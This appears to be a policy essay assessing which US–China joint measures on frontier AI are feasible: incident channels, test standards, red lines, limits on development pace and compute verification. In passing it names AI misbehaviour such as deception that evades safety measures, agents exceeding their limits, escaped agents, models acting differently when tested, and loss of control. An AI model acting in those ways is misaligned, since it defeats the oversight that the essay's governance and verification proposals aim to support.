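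The last point seems strongest to me, provided the two governments give the job to duty officers. If the message has to go from Bessent to He Lifeng, the channel will probably work for a small accident in a calm month but fail during a crisis over Taiwan. American and Soviet operators tested their line every hour, while neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a first test of this one.

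## Which joint measures are feasible

The incident channel is the only joint mechanism for frontier AI that the two governments have agreed to build. Experts have proposed much more, from a common definition of an incident to limits on how fast companies develop AI. Some of these measures need little more than political approval, while others depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Five tests for a joint measure

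The record of US–China talks suggests five tests:

1. Both governments want the measure for its own sake, so neither has to pay the other for it.
2. Each has an agency able to carry it out.
3. It reveals little that would help the other side attack or catch up.
4. Each side can see whether the other complies.
5. It would survive a downturn in relations, such as a new tariff war.

The first test rules out any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Chinese negotiators may want such a deal most, but the Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject it. The best reason, from Sheehan, is that making AI safe takes sustained effort, which a half-hearted concession won't produce. A promise made in exchange for chips would also last only as long as the deliveries. The test counts against some American proposals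 too, such as restricting open-weight models. That would hurt Chinese companies far more than American ones, so Beijing would presumably want something in return.

The grades below are rough judgements. "Partly" means that a measure passes for some of its parts, or in one country only.

| Measure | Wanted without payment | Agencies exist | Reveals little | Compliance visible | Survives a downturn |
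|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident definition and reporting window | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Exchange of testing methods, without results | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Common test standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Pre-release testing, each side at home | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Joint work against biological misuse | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
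| Joint work against cyber misuse | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ban on red-line behaviours | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | No | No | No |

The measures that do best are mostly ones each country can carry out at home. They are also the least ambitious.

### Incidents, tests and standards

GCSP suggests that a shared definition of a critical incident could cover theft of a model's weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. Stolen weights are fairly easy to recognise, but "behaviour outside intended limits" could include any agent that rents a server without permission. Officials would need to narrow that category, or they would soon receive so many reports that they would stop reading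 them.

GCSP also proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours, similar to the one in New York's RAISE Act. That seems reasonable for a company reporting to its own government but too slow for one government warning another about, for example, an escaped agent. The EU's code of practice is a more useful model because its deadlines depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and up to 15 for some other harms.

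Some in China are interested in these details. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao wants the two sides to name the responsible departments and clarify which incidents require notification. His Tsinghua colleague Zhou Bo asks for clear conditions for making contact. Both are scholars, but a state newspaper would be unlikely to print these proposals if Beijing strongly opposed them.

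Exchanging test methods is more delicate, because some tests can also be used to train models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of evaluating whether a model can help with offensive cyber operations. Such an evaluation typically consists of hacking exercises and a program that scores the answers. A developer can train a model by letting it attempt the exercises and rewarding high scores, so sharing them with the scoring program also gives the recipient a way to train a model to hack.

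Other methods are less risky to share. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan, at a Brookings event in October, suggested discussing how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build sandboxes that contain them. The US government already has some experience of sharing methods selectively. Asia Society reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic also built classifiers for nuclear safeguards and are sharing the methodology with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing with Beijing would be a much bigger step, but it would rely on the same separation between a method and the secrets behind it.

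The article *MAD problem* describes an arrangement in which both countries agree on how to test models but do not share the results. It cites Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who notes that data for monitoring safety is hard to distinguish from data that matters for development. Withholding results deals with that problem but provides much less reassurance. An American official would know that Chinese laboratories had a good test for deception, but not whether any Chinese model had passed it.

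In an Oxford-led study, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered whether working together on technical safety research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable. Protocols make sense because researchers can write down how to run a test or handle an incident without giving others access to a model. A further reason to work together on verification is that neither government would trust a monitoring device that only the other had designed.

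The study's caution also applies to a proposal in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress (CAP), a left-leaning Washington think tank. CAP wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and control, arguing that such techniques give no lasting competitive advantage. But RAND notes that research into how models work internally, which people pursue largely for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips, including Chinese ones. CAP is probably right about most control techniques, but someone would have to review the work before publication.

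Common test standards avoid most of these difficulties because standards are public anyway. China's TC260 and the US institute NIST could draft them, and both countries already take part in the international standards committee on AI. A standard could specify how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and whether its safeguards are switched on. This would help with disputes like the one over how far DeepSeek V4 lagged behind American models, but it would not require anyone to run the tests.

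Both countries already test models before release, but for different purposes and with different force. The obvious next step is for each to test at home for biological misuse and loss of control, then publish the date of each test, who ran it and which risks it covered. Even American testing is currently hard to observe. The Center for American Progress describes the procedure under Trump's June order as a secret licensing system in practice and says it exempts Chinese open-weight models.

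Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggests closing that gap by having cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face host a foreign open model only after it passes American safety tests. This would give Moonshot a commercial reason to test thoroughly, and China might adopt a similar rule. But a determined attacker could still download the model from a Chinese site, and Beijing would suspect a trade barrier unless American open models faced the same tests.

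### Work against non-state misuse

Screening DNA orders is the most promising joint measure against biological misuse. Each country can require it at home, and officials can compare rules without discussing any particular pathogen. Sharing the names of suspects would be much harder because governments disagree about who counts as a terrorist.

Joint measures against cyber misuse are hard to achieve because criminals and intelligence services can use the same knowledge. China Daily reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings favours "selective sharing", which would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would avoid revealing secret software flaws, but officials could learn much of the shared information from the news.

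Xiao suggests some less sensitive measures, including compatible watermarks for AI-generated content, coordinated responses to deepfakes and work against AI-enabled fraud. Chinese and American police both want fewer scams, and a watermark doesn't reveal how to build a better model. These measures would pass most of the five tests. However, they have little to do with catastrophic risk, so success would mainly show that the two governments can complete a joint project.

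### Red lines and limits on pace

The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the talks to produce a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his list of subjects: AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. The list mixes shared fears with accusations one side makes against the other. A red line on model theft would probably fail the first test, because Beijing would see agreeing to it as a confession. A ban on behaviours such as self-replication fails the second and fourth, because no agency in either country is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed the line.

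Limits on the pace of development are the least feasible joint measure. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The letter didn't specify how to do this. More than 1,300 had signed it by September, according to CAP, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. On September 8, Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

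Bessent's argument assumes that restraint is pointless unless the other side joins in. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. These views are compatible, as a simple example shows. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
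|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but neither knows what the other will do. If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to it, and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes the same point without the arithmetic, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that could give each side enough confidence without requiring trust.

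The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on one of them. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and more confidence in the other side wouldn't change that. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is a reason to value winning that highly. A government that took loss of control seriously would value winning less, because it might not be able to control the resulting AI. So the disagreement is partly about how likely a disaster is, which game theory can't settle.

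### What verifying a limit would take

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. (GCSP treats 10^26 to 10^27 as a workable band for deciding which models need extra scrutiny, not as a ceiling.) The computing used in a training run is roughly

C = N × r × u × t

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* the peak speed of each, *u* the share of that speed the developer achieves, and *t* the time in seconds. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak speed for 100 days, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 of them, which would draw something like 40 megawatts with cooling. A developer could also use 10,000 chips for about 290 days.

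Inspectors would therefore first have to know how many chips each country had. If a country owned the equivalent of two million H100s and inspectors missed just 2%, those 40,000 chips would be enough for a forbidden training run. If the limit were 10^27 operations, the country would have to hide about 290,000 chips, or more than 14% of its total. A high limit is much easier to verify than a low one, but it also allows more dangerous models.

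Inspectors can't tell from a chip count alone whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the record matched the snapshots. Newer training methods complicate this because much of the training now consists of a model attempting tasks and learning from the scores, which looks a lot like ordinary use from the outside.

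Even with perfect monitoring, negotiators would have to lower a limit on computing power regularly, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable AI systems with the same number of operations. A limit on automated research would be even harder to enforce, since inspectors would need to know what a company's AI agents were working on.

Parts of a system for tracking AI chips and data centres already exist. Satellite photographs and building permits show outsiders roughly where the largest data centres are and how much power they can use. Chipmakers have sales records, although smuggling makes them incomplete, and Huawei has no reason to show its own to Washington. Nvidia has built optional software that can help show where a chip is. But in July 2025, after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia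 over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors.

The two countries appear to have no jointly trusted device, inspection agreement or exchange of chip counts. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks governments to speed up work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other. This work is worth doing whether or not one supports a pause, because without it a future president who wanted a limit would have no way to verify compliance.

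### How ambitious the talks should be

Xiao would start with designated emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, because both governments still lack capacity and a modest arrangement could grow. But a contact without authority can only pass messages upwards. Her first step remains unfinished because the two governments have not yet named the offices for the incident channel.

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges among technical experts, without negotiation. They fear that bargaining would bring in chips and model access, where agreement is unlikely, and they would consider red lines only after some trust had returned. The best argument against their proposal is that nobody would have to use what they learned. A company in a hurry could ignore a good test its government had obtained from abroad. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports a different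 worry among critics, that Beijing will use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. It concedes that this may be true but adds that Beijing has since paid more attention to AI's risks.

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of parallel action from Sheehan, who expects more from it than they do. He thinks officials can learn by talking to their counterparts whether they have thought seriously about a risk, even if they can't take promises at face value. Without that knowledge, each side will assume the other is racing recklessly. His approach works best for dangers a country would want to reduce even if it had no rival, and less well when a rival's progress creates the pressure to cut corners. Sheehan accepts that parallel measures may not be enough.

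Triolo wants to define red lines because a crisis mechanism needs some agreement on what counts as a crisis. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this premature. At the October event, the former negotiator James Andrew Lewis also rejected arms control as a framework for now, citing different perceptions of risk and a lack of data, and said he preferred standards, principles and guidelines. A short list of incidents that require a call would give Triolo part of what he wants without either side having to ban anything.

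Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, envisages limits on both countries, but not yet. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he argues that an agreement now would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it. He would tighten export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing might then fear American AI enough to accept limits in return for modest American ones. He wants the current dialogue to be narrow and focused on safety, much as MacCarthy and Schonander do, although they criticise him as if he wanted to use it to negotiate limits.

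The main problem with McGuire's plan is that an offer from a country two years ahead would confirm what he says Chinese military strategists believe, that great powers use arms control to protect their advantages. The country making the offer would also have less reason to limit itself. The gap may be closing, too. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year.

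CAP wants the two governments to start discussing pace now, because control techniques need time to catch up with AI's abilities. It argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to listen, since an uncontrolled model from an American laboratory could threaten the party's rule. It proposed five results for the September talks:

- an emergency line
- a definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a working group on pace
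- a declaration in favour of publishing safety research
- a joint statement by the presidents on loss of control

The governments agreed to the first and set a date for more talks, but their published texts don't mention pace. Critics have said publicly, and perhaps to CAP's researchers, that nobody could monitor such a deal and that it would weaken the US. They are right about monitoring for now. CAP correctly replies that talking has little downside, but a limit would have a larger one.

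Nearly everyone cited here would accept a narrow technical dialogue that leaves chips out. They disagree about what would make limits possible later. MacCarthy and Schonander say trust, McGuire says American leverage, and CAP says a shared fear of losing control. US policy, with talks in September and tighter chip rules in November, most resembles McGuire's proposal.

Nobody knows which of these conditions will arrive, so it makes sense to prepare for several. A RAND paper of May 2026 takes this approach. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that the paper starts from the premise that keeping options open for later engagement with China serves American interests, and that it proposes five lines of effort. Building verification tools and drafting incident forms would both fit that premise. The risk is that governments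 treat preparation as a substitute for decisions, particularly if AI development outpaces the planning.

### What Europe, Britain and Singapore could add

The EU's main contribution would be rules that already apply to both American and Chinese developers. The AI Office could publish its form for reporting serious incidents, with anonymised examples, and Washington and Beijing could adapt it rather than negotiate a new one. Washington is unlikely to adopt the rules themselves, given American hostility to European regulation.

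Britain has tested both American and Chinese models. Its AI Security Institute also publishes Inspect, free evaluation software that laboratories in both China and the United States can download. This is a practical start on common tests. However, Beijing is unlikely to accept Britain as a neutral inspector, because British and American intelligence agencies work closely together.

Singapore is better placed as a host. It began a digital policy dialogue with the CAC in 2024 and already hosts the Singapore Consensus meetings. It could run a standing group of experts on test methods that could keep meeting if Washington and Beijing suspended their official talks.
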